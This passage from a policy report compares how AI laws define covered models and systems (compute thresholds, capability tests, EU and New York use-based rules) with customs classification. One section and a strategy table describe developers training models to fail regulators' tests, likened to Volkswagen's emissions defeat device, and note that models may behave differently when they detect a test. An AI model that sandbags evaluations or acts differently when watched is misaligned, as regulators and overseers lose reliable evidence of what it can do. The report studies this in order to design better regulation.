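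A model with middling test results and many business users would be harder to classify, because the annex doesn't weight the criteria and a model can qualify through its "impact" as well as its capabilities. American judges had the same difficulty deciding what the Nissan Pathfinder was mainly for.

### How effort and tools change the score

A model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the test and on how much the tester spends. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the operator of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, recorded 62.7 percent for OpenAI's Astra with the standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter for the model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. A statute with a threshold of 80 percent would have to specify which setup counted.

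Spending more can also raise a system's score. In First Proof's October test, Astra on its own solved seven of ten research problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, a system academics built on top of Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.4 ten attempts at each Tier 4 problem. The share it solved at least once was as large as the share the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro solved in its scored run.

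The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of what Astra can do in those conditions, but a regulator would need to decide whether the law is concerned with those conditions.

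Mistakes in setup can also make a good model look weak. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom of the 33 models in the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues because it kept reaching its text limit before submitting an answer. They describe the ranking as a proof of concept and say a real one would need to be far more rigorous. A regulator that made the same error would exempt one of the strongest models of its day.

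Under a capability test, a model's legal status could change after release even if its developer does nothing, because an outsider may find a better way to use it. Customs officers don't face this problem when they classify pullovers.

### When the maker wants to do badly

Developers normally want high scores because they help sell a model. But if a high score brings legal duties, a developer may prefer a low one on the regulator's test. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to limit this, since a model that does badly on well-known benchmarks will look bad to customers. They also propose banning developers from training on the test questions. If the regulator got a better result than the developer with the same methods, the regulator's result would count.

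Reputation is a weak safeguard if a product can behave one way in the test and another way for customers. Volkswagen sold about 480,000 such diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015. According to a September 2015 notice from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, the cars' software recognised an emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the emission controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's software made this switch automatically, whereas Ford needed port workers to undo its change to the vans.

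Regulators' laboratory tests missed this for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after officials made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

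An AI developer could try something similar by training a model to fail questions that resemble the regulator's. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody intended them to, so a low score can mislead an honest developer too.

The design of the test determines how far a developer would have to deliberately lower a model's scores to escape the legal definition. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages and excluding any model that scores below 65 percent on the first benchmark, MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek-V3 could have escaped by losing just over 11 points on that benchmark. Under the combined formula, it would have had to lose about 32 points there, which would be much more conspicuous.

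### Deciding model by model: the United States in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted particular models without a settled definition of which models concerned it. An executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

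According to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026), the framework was almost final in late July, but it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether participation was really voluntary. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

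There is a reasonable case for deciding model by model. Without a fixed threshold, developers cannot design models to fall just below it, and officials can act on a new danger before anyone revises a benchmark. The EU also sees a need for such decisions, which AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes as a complement to the Act's threshold, for models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Brundage and colleagues mention that discretion can also let technically knowledgeable regulators quickly exempt models that a threshold has caught by mistake.

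But the EU's version of this power has limits. The Commission must base its decisions on the criteria in the annex and publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk. A developer can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months. An importer who disagrees with Customs can at least argue in court about the words of a published heading, as Heartland did over "foreign substances". Anthropic had no published definition to compare its models with before the Commerce Department acted.

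### A definition that a federal body keeps up to date

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, define frontier models. CAISI would consult companies, write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks in the legislation, and update it regularly. The think tank notes that California's law requires only an annual reassessment. It argues that too broad a category would subject harmless models to costly audits and reports and make the rules less focused on exceptional models.

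Bommasani and colleagues support part of this idea, since they say policymakers should be able to replace the metric as well as adjust its value. An agency can make either change faster than a legislature can, and much faster than the HS Committee can revise the tariff list.

The Center for Data Innovation wants a category that is based on dangerous capabilities and stays small, but the number of models with any given capability grows as training gets cheaper. CAISI would eventually have to give up one of these aims.

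Capacity is another difficulty. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that CAISI had substantially fewer resources. With a small staff, CAISI would depend heavily on the companies it consulted, and those companies would know best which benchmark suited their next model. Developers would also find it harder to plan under capability tests. Brundage and colleagues concede that cruder proxies such as compute and revenue are often more predictable for regulated firms.

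### The four questions applied to capability tests

A capability test determines which systems a law covers less clearly than the word "capability" suggests. A score of 97.6 percent is exact, but it means little until someone has specified the version of the test, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts. If the test compares a system with the best models, someone must also choose the index and the reference model.

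Outsiders can test a released model, which makes its capability much easier to check than its training compute. But they can't test a model before it exists, and Hobbhahn and colleagues say that predicting ability from the planned scale of training is still unreliable. A capability test therefore works poorly for duties that apply during training, such as protecting an unfinished model from theft. Developers also need public questions to test their own models, but models may have seen those questions in training. FrontierMath is mostly private, yet OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro did no better on those 28 than on the ones Epoch AI had kept back, but a regulator could hardly give such access to a company it was testing.

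A developer that really makes a model less capable gives up what its customers pay for, as importers did when they lowered the sugar content. Capability is therefore a good criterion against lawful redesign. It is much weaker against concealment, because a developer that can make a model fail the regulator's test doesn't have to make it less capable. As with false customs declarations, the remedy is inspection, which for AI means testing models as customers use them, as the West Virginia researchers did with the cars.

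A legal definition based on a fixed test score goes out of date within months as models improve. A definition that compares models with the best ones keeps up with the technology, but it stops covering older models that are still dangerous, as does a compute threshold that rises with the largest training run. If a law is meant to prevent a particular harm, its regulator needs a test for that harm.

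## Definitions by use: high-risk AI and automated decisions

Suppose one firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants on GPT-6 Astra and another builds one on a small model that runs on a laptop. A compute threshold or a capability test would treat the two tools differently, but a definition by use treats them alike, because an applicant whom either tool ranks at the bottom is unlikely to get an interview. The EU AI Act has an elaborate definition by use, but its rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. New York City has enforced a narrower one for hiring tools since 2023, so most of the evidence on how firms respond comes from there.

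### What counts as an AI system

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its recitals, or introductory explanations, exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that gives an applicant two points for a degree and one for each year of experience is therefore probably not covered. A program that derives similar points from records of past hires falls under the Act, even if both reject the same applicants.

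Many governments have had trouble defining AI. Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 100 legal definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would cover a basic calculator, and another third had no definition. A broad definition causes fewer problems in the EU than it might elsewhere, because the law imposes few or no duties on most systems that meet it. The larger compliance costs depend on whether a system is high-risk.

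### Two routes to high risk

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* reproduces the current rules. On the first route, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. On the second, it is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas:

- biometrics
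- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Within each area, only the listed uses count. For example, one entry covers systems that judge the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings, so it does not cover a tool that scores companies from their balance sheets.

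The first route depends on the phrase "safety component", which caused much of the uncertainty in appliedAI's study of 106 systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, redefined the term. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control do not count, unless their failure would be dangerous. The change should help the maker of a tool that only tunes a machine's performance, but it doesn't clearly settle the case appliedAI raised, in which a backup prevents harm whenever the AI fails.

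The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. Systems on the Annex III list must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those on the product route from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. As a result, nobody has had to classify a system under these rules as of December 2026.

A provider (the Act's word for the firm that develops a system and sells it under its own name) can gain from launching early. If it lawfully sells one unit before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Few software firms would want to go long without significant design changes, but those that can would benefit. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

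The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

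### The provider's intended purpose

A system falls under Annex III if its provider intends it for a listed use. The evidence of that intent is the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. Judges relied on similar material to decide what Ford's vans were for.

A provider therefore produces most of the evidence that determines its system's category. The European Commission tries to limit this advantage. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or advertising promote them. If it presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable.

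Read literally, this would make a general chatbot high-risk unless its maker ruled out hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses in all its materials, which makers will presumably do. If a recruiter then pastes 200 CVs into the chatbot and asks for a ranking, the employer may take on the provider's duties, because the Act transfers them to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An authority would struggle to find out about such a use, since the only record might be a chat log.

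### The exemption that providers apply themselves

Article 6(3) takes some listed systems out of the high-risk class because they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The Commission says providers need not assess the risk separately, but the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
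- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as a drafted text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Under the Commission's draft, customs software that picks out suspicious consignments by route, container number and description is not profiling, because it evaluates goods.

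The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before putting the system on sale, show them to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to get around the rules.

### A ranking tool, step by step

A company might use a tool that reads CVs, compares them with the records of people it hired before, and ranks the applicants by fit. A recruiter sees the ranking and can ignore it.

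1. The tool is an AI system, because it infers the order from data.
2. It is not a product covered by EU safety law or a safety component of one, so the first route does not apply.
3. The provider sells it for recruitment, which Annex III lists.
4. The provider's best argument for an exemption is that the tool only prepares for the recruiter's decision. The Commission's draft limits preparation to general help, such as pointing an official to the relevant legal provisions. A recommendation or evaluation of a particular case goes too far.
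5. The argument would fail anyway, because the tool uses personal data to predict how well applicants would do the job, which is profiling.

The recruiter's freedom to ignore the list makes no difference, because the European Commission reasons that a human reviewer does not change what a system is for. A provider may use the reviewer's role to help show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, but the provider cannot make the system low-risk just by requiring someone to check the output.

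The European Commission's *Employment* page reaches the same result for a tool of this kind and gives many neighbouring cases.

| What the tool does | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter who can override it | High-risk |
| Searches websites and CV databases by the recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
| Organises the CVs received into a database that recruiters can search | On the list but exempt |
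| Checks whether an applicant belongs to the bar association | On the list but exempt |
| Suggests vacancies to jobseekers on behalf of an employment agency | High-risk |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who uses the tool independently | Not on the list |

The last two rows describe almost the same function but differ in who controls the tool. This distinction is sensible because an agency's software can keep someone from hearing about a job, and a jobseeker's own software is less likely to.

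The second and third rows are harder to separate. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for applicants with five years' experience and a nursing qualification also gets a shortlist. Perhaps the difference is that the recruiter makes the selection and the software only finds the matching records, but this is less clear when the search function is good. The Commission's own page describes the CV database as a "narrow procedural" task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, which shows how easily the conditions can be confused.

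A provider that wants to stay exempt can leave out scores and rankings. It would then lose much of its market, because employers with thousands of applicants buy these tools to avoid reading every CV. Leaving them out would also remove some of the risk, since people would have to choose the criteria and could be asked to defend them.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. The law covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

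The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gave that phrase a narrow meaning. An employer's use of the output counts in only three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgment.

An employer that gives the tool's score 40 percent of the weight in screening applicants, and 30 percent each to experience and a written answer, needs an audit. If it weights all three equally, it doesn't need one, because the score no longer outweighs the others. The software and the applicants are the same in both cases, and the same people may be rejected. An employer whose recruiters look only at the top 50 names on the tool's list can't easily argue that the score doesn't outweigh other criteria, since the tool alone has screened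 out everyone else. But nobody outside the company can see how recruiters combine the scores.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

There are at least three possible explanations for a missing report, and an employer's website looks the same under all of them. Some employers may not use such a tool. Others may use one but fall outside the definition, or believe they do, because they give its score no more weight than other criteria. Still others may be covered and ignore the law. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and one that decides it is not covered does not have to tell the city or explain why. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because a missing report did not establish a violation.

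An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, suggests that the third group is not small. The city department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also reported that the department had received only two complaints in about two years, and that three quarters of their test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline were misrouted.

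Part of the shortage of audits therefore comes from weak enforcement, which a better definition would not fix. A first violation costs the employer only $500. But the narrow definition also makes enforcement harder, because the city may have to prove how much weight a recruiter gave a score. The two figures don't show how much of the shortage each cause explains. Finding out would require examining the internal practices of a sample of employers, including those that published nothing.

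The EU's exemption would leave better evidence than New York's law, because providers must register the systems they exempt. But a provider that decides its tool is not on the Annex III list registers nothing, so those tools would be as hard to count as New York's.

### How much the machine's answer has to count

Colorado's legislature tried a much broader definition in its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205. The Act called a system high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as employment, housing, credit or health care. An AI output could be a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. An employer that gave a hiring tool's score a third of the weight would have been covered, because that is enough to change who gets an interview.

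The Act never took effect in that form. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which starts to apply in January 2027. The new law drops the "high-risk" label and covers automated decision-making technology that materially influences a consequential decision. The definition now depends on what an output does rather than what it could do, which makes it easier to defend as proportionate but harder to apply before anyone has used the tool. The wording resembles the EU's exemption, but under the EU rules a provider has to justify exempting a tool that is already on the list, whereas in Colorado material influence is one condition for coverage.

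Companies also try to influence such wording before it becomes law. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) report in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed policies that would cover AI only if it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. They point out that this might let Workday argue that its own systems are outside the rules because they collect AI signals for someone else to act on.

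The table applies each wording to an employer that gives a ranking tool's score the same weight as two other criteria.

| Law or proposal | How much the AI output must count | Is the tool covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Ranking applicants is enough | Yes |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Capable of altering the outcome | Yes |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Materially influences the decision | Probably |
| New York City | More than any other criterion | No |
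| Workday's proposal | Controlling factor | Probably not |

The EU's definition is based on the tool's purpose, so it is the only one in which the weight an employer gives the tool's output hardly matters. The others depend partly on how recruiters use the tool.

### Predicted and observed ways around the AI Act

Yew and colleagues, who are computer scientists, looked for weaknesses in the AI Act the way a security team looks for weaknesses in software. They focused on "avoision", by which they mean keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They included a strategy only if it was lawful on its face, ran against the Act's aims and saved the firm money. They estimate from earlier studies that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems.

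They sort the strategies into three tiers by what a firm tries to escape. In the first, the firm tries to stay outside the Act altogether. In the second, it claims an exemption, such as the one for scientific research or the one for open-source software. In the third, it accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with lighter obligations.

Yew and colleagues' first-tier examples include the nominal human reviewer. A firm puts a person between the AI and the decision, then argues that the arrangement is no longer "machine-based" or autonomous enough to be an AI system. Yew and colleagues worry that the reviewer may pass on the system's mistakes, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice. In a bolder variation, the AI and the reviewer are both outside the EU, and the firm says that only a human decision reached Europe.

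The basic version of this argument looks weak, because the Act's definition lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system, and a recommendation normally goes to a person who decides. In its draft, the Commission also rejects the argument for systems listed in Annex III. It would work better in New York, where whether the law applies depends on how much weight a recruiter gives the score.

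Most of the strategies were predictions. Yew and colleagues say that firms were still working out how to respond to the Act and that little avoidance had been documented. They support their predictions mainly with conduct under other laws.

| Strategy | Tier | Evidence that Yew and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| Add a nominal human reviewer | Scope | Predicted, with a similar argument from US medical-device law |
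| Put rule-based software on top of the AI | Scope | Predicted |
| Keep servers outside the EU | Scope | Predicted; Google made a similar argument under an Illinois privacy law, and the judge refused to dismiss the case |
| Label commercial work as research | Exemption | Predicted; Japan used a research exemption to go on hunting whales |
| Sell an education tool as a general-purpose model | Category | May already be happening |
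| Train a model to do badly on tests | Category | Researchers have shown that it can be done |
| Describe the intended uses narrowly, so that customers become the providers | Category | Predicted; Microsoft told students that their schools were responsible for their data |

The evidence that companies may already be using this strategy is ambiguous. Yew and colleagues cite companies that describe their AI as general-purpose and also offer it to schools, but a company could do both without considering the Act, because a general assistant is useful in schools. The Commission's draft, which came a year later, would also remove much of the strategy's benefit, since a provider that promotes a listed use couldn't rely on the general-purpose label.

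In their own comparison with vehicle tariffs, Yew and colleagues say Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were looser for trucks. To avoid the import duty on trucks, they say, it imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then tore out the seats. The second step so closely resembles what Ford did with its vans that the paper may have merged two cases. Either way, two laws can classify one vehicle for different purposes, and a manufacturer may want a different classification under each. The same will soon be true of a hiring tool sold in New York, Denver and Paris.

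### Where the model ends and the system begins

The AI Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models and providers of AI systems, so firms need to know which of the two they are selling. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms, but only 43 of an AI model. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model without defining a model. Most official definitions come from a few sources, chiefly a textbook by Russell and Norvig and the work of the OECD, so they have the same gaps.

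Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, "model" should mean the trained parameters and the architecture, and "system" should mean the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, a CV-ranking tool built on someone else's language model is a system, and the instructions for ranking CVs are part of the system, not the model.

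That would help counter one of the strategies Yew and colleagues describe. A company that buys a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if it modifies the system substantially. To avoid those duties, it might change the system's behaviour through written instructions instead of further training, and argue that it had not changed the model. That argument is much weaker if the instructions are part of the system, though someone still has to decide what counts as a substantial modification.

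Three disputes show why the boundary between a model and the system built around it matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added drew out the behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Those disclosures changed the system, but the personal data may have remained embedded in the model. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was separate from its database of faces. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in privacy law mainly explain that outcome, so this is the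 weakest of the three examples.

Customs officials had similar trouble classifying the Ethernet adapter, but only a duty rate was at stake. If the boundary between model and system is unclear, two companies can each say the other is responsible for rejecting an applicant.

### Checking what a system is for

A definition by use depends on what the provider says a system is for and, in some laws, on how much the system's output affects a decision. The stated purpose is fairly easy to see, because a provider that wants customers has to tell them what the product does, and a regulator can read the brochure before the product reaches anyone. Cozy Comfort's advertising was public for the same reason. The effect on a decision doesn't exist until someone uses the tool, and then only the user can observe it. A law that relies on this effect can't easily require a developer to take precautions in advance.

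Ways of escaping a definition differ as much in what companies lose as in how visible they are. A provider that removes the ranking from a ranking tool loses sales, but an employer loses almost nothing by giving the tool's score a third of the weight instead of 40 percent, or by asking a busy recruiter to approve a list. Of the definitions compared here, New York's is the easiest to escape without changing what happens to applicants. The EU's is harder to escape, at least on paper, but providers will apply the exemption themselves, and the authorities that are supposed to check them are still being set up.

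Lists of uses go out of date more slowly than limits on compute or test scores, because uses such as hiring will outlast today's models. The Commission must review the Annex III list every year and can add uses to it without a new law. The approach is weaker in assuming that each product has a purpose. The Ford case showed that this purpose can be hard to settle even for a van. A general assistant can both rank job applicants and plan a holiday, and its maker may not know that it has done either.

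## What keeps customs categories working, and how much of it AI law has

Governments still collect duties even though importers redesign and misdeclare goods. The United States took in about $77 billion in fiscal 2024. Even Madagascar, whose inspectors corrected few declarations, collected about four fifths of the duty it was owed on the French containers that researchers matched. This is partly because the categories are well worded, and partly because customs authorities have institutions for settling doubts, updating the list of categories and punishing false declarations. AI laws have copied some of these institutions.

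### Rulings before the goods ship

An importer who is unsure of a product's code can describe the product to Customs before shipping it and ask for a binding ruling. American officers usually answer within 30 days, at no charge. The ruling binds every US port as long as the goods match the description. To change a ruling that has stood for 60 days, Customs must publish the proposed change, take comments for at least 30 days, and wait another 60 days after announcing its decision before the change takes effect. In the EU, a ruling from one member state binds customs offices in all of them for three years.

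In 2001 the U.S. Supreme Court decided a dispute over day planners, which Customs had admitted duty-free for years and then moved to a category with a 4 percent duty. The justices noted that 46 customs offices were issuing 10,000 to 15,000 rulings a year, and declined to give rulings produced at that rate the force of law. Rulings are quick and easy to issue, but a court can still overturn them. Customs publishes its rulings in a searchable database of more than 200,000.

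Rulings also give Customs information, because an importer has to describe the product to get one. That information is only as good as the description, and Heartland's left out what would happen to the molasses. Domestic producers can also petition Customs to revoke a ruling when they think a competitor's goods are in the wrong category, as the American sugar producers did.

The nearest counterpart in AI law is the European Commission's guidelines, which give many worked examples but are not binding. A provider cannot ask for a binding decision on its own hiring tool. The AI Act has two partial substitutes. National authorities can supervise a system's development in a "regulatory sandbox", and a participant that follows their guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can also ask the Commission to find that the model poses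 no systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois have nothing comparable to a ruling.

Rulings would suit some disputes about training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a compute threshold leaves open. They ask whether repeated work counts twice if a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, and whether compute counts if a developer used it on an experimental technique that did not improve the model. An official could answer such questions from a written description, without seeing the model, and publish the answers with the developer's name removed.

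### Revising the list

The next edition of the HS, which takes effect on 1 January 2028, contains 299 sets of changes, according to Freight News' *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026). The changes create 428 subheadings and delete 172, for a total of 5,852, but add only six headings, so most of the change is in the finer categories. Once the WCO's council recommends a revision, governments have six months to object, and silence counts as consent. They then have two years to change their laws and software and train staff. Meanwhile, the WCO prepares correlation tables matching old codes to new ones, according to the World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*.

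Some of the changes respond to disputes. The 2022 edition had no full definition of dietary supplements, which can look like either food or medicine. The WCO is amending their classification to reduce the risk of litigation, according to Freight News' *HS 2028 amends the classification of dietary supplements* (2026). Between editions, the HS Committee also rules on individual products. In one 2025 session, it made 66 classification decisions and issued 14 new published opinions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Amendments to 2028 Harmonized Schedule Advanced* (2025).

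California's counterpart is faster but weaker. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only advise, so the definitions change only if the Legislature passes a new law, whereas an HS revision goes ahead unless governments object.

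The European Commission's power to amend its thresholds is closer to the HS procedure, since a change takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states block it. The process is also much quicker than a six-year cycle. But the Commission can leave a threshold unchanged indefinitely, whereas the HS Committee has a calendar and a standing agenda.

### The duty to declare, and penalties for a wrong code

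Since 1993 American law has required importers to use "reasonable care" when they classify goods. Customs can ask to see the supporting records for up to five years. Importers have normally taken reasonable care if they gave a customs broker full information or followed a ruling, but may not have if they copied the supplier's code without checking it.

The penalty for a wrong code depends on the importer's state of mind and is charged on top of the missing duty. The table shows the penalty limits for the earlier example of a $20,000 Ford van on which the importer paid $4,500 too little.

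| Importer's conduct | Maximum penalty | On the van |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Twice the missing duty | $9,000 |
| Gross negligence | Four times the missing duty | $18,000 |
| Fraud | The goods' value in the United States | $20,000 or more |

The first two limits cannot exceed the value of the goods. An importer who reports a negligent mistake before learning of an investigation pays only the duty and interest. For fraud, early disclosure cuts the maximum penalty to the amount of the missing duty, or $4,500 for the van. Importers therefore have a reason to recheck their own records.

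Private citizens can also enforce customs law. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knows that a company is cheating the federal government can sue on the government's behalf. The company can owe three times what it withheld, plus a penalty for each false claim, and the person who sued gets a share of the money.

In 2022 Mark Stover sued Ceratizit USA, which distributes tungsten carbide, a hard material used in cutting tools, under the False Claims Act. The company settled for $54.4 million in December 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Ceratizit USA LLC Agrees to Pay $54.4M*. The government alleged that the company had knowingly used wrong tariff codes from June 2015 to March 2024, had declared Chinese products as Taiwanese from August 2020, and had sold some goods without the required mark of origin. Stover received about $9.75 million, or 18 percent of the settlement. Crowell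 & Moring's *Record-Setting False Claims Act Settlement Highlights DOJ Commitment to Customs Enforcement* (2025) calls this the largest known customs settlement under the Act.

The $54.4 million settlement covers all the allegations, so it does not show how much duty went unpaid because of the alleged misclassification. It involved no finding of liability. If the allegations are true, the misclassification had gone on for about seven years when Stover sued, and border inspection had not stopped it.

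Laws on frontier models have weaker penalties than customs law. In California, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, including false or misleading statements (McGuireWoods, 2025). Illinois caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). These limits do not grow with the size of the model, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs something like $160 million. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which is much closer in scale to a customs penalty.

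California protects employees who report safety problems but does not pay them for reporting. The False Claims Act would rarely help, because concealing a model's training compute does not normally make a developer owe the government money.

A more basic difference is that Customs has records from both sides of each boundary, because importers declare a code for every commercial shipment, including duty-free goods. Economists could not have estimated misclassification without these records. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, but nobody has to report a model that stays below it. The EU's register of exempted high-risk systems is a partial exception. Without such records, a regulator has the same difficulty as the investigators who looked for New York City's missing audits.

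### Goods altered in minor respects

Ordinary tariff law lets importers design around a heading, but anti-dumping law is stricter. An anti-dumping order covers a particular product from a particular country, so a foreign producer could otherwise avoid it by making a trivial change. In 1988 Congress extended these orders to goods "altered in form or appearance in minor respects", even if the change moves them to another tariff code. To decide whether a change is minor, the Commerce Department compares the two products' physical characteristics, buyers' expectations, uses and marketing, and considers how much the change cost relative to the product's value.

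One such order covered Mexican steel wire rod with a diameter of at least 5.00 millimetres. A Mexican producer, Deacero, shipped rod of 4.75 millimetres. Commerce found that this was a minor alteration and that the order applied. The trade court disagreed because the order's wording set a minimum diameter, but in 2016 the Federal Circuit sided with Commerce, reasoning that a literal reading would leave the rule on minor alterations without effect. The same court had held in 1998, however, that the rule cannot cover goods that an order expressly excludes.

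If this rule had applied to ordinary duties in 1912, Bernard Citroen might have lost, because taking pearls off a silk cord is a very minor alteration.

A developer that trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations is also 5 percent below the line, and it has no obligations under the Californian, New York or Illinois laws, none of which has a rule on minor alterations. New York's original clause on distilled models would have covered some of these cases, but the legislature removed it. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold. Its power is broader than Commerce's in one way, because it needs to show only that the model is capable or influential enough, not that the developer made a small change to get under the line.

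### Outside audits

Illinois has gone further than other states in checking developers' claims. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from 2028 every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, according to Cooley (2026), a law firm. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state. Auditors may have no financial interest in the company, and their pay may not depend on what they find, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

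The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, whereas Customs audits importers with its own staff. The Illinois audit also applies only to companies that accept they are large frontier developers, so a company that had understated its training compute would not hire an auditor. Cooley warns clients that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the process. Customs law handles this tension better, because an importer that finds and reports its own mistake pays a lower penalty.

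California has so far relied on disclosure. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe the law as an exchange in which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and government bodies get the means to check. Ziosi and colleagues expect early choices to matter for years, including which companies the law covers and how detailed the published frameworks must be. They also say that the state needs more capacity for evaluation and assessment, which suggests that checking lags behind disclosure.

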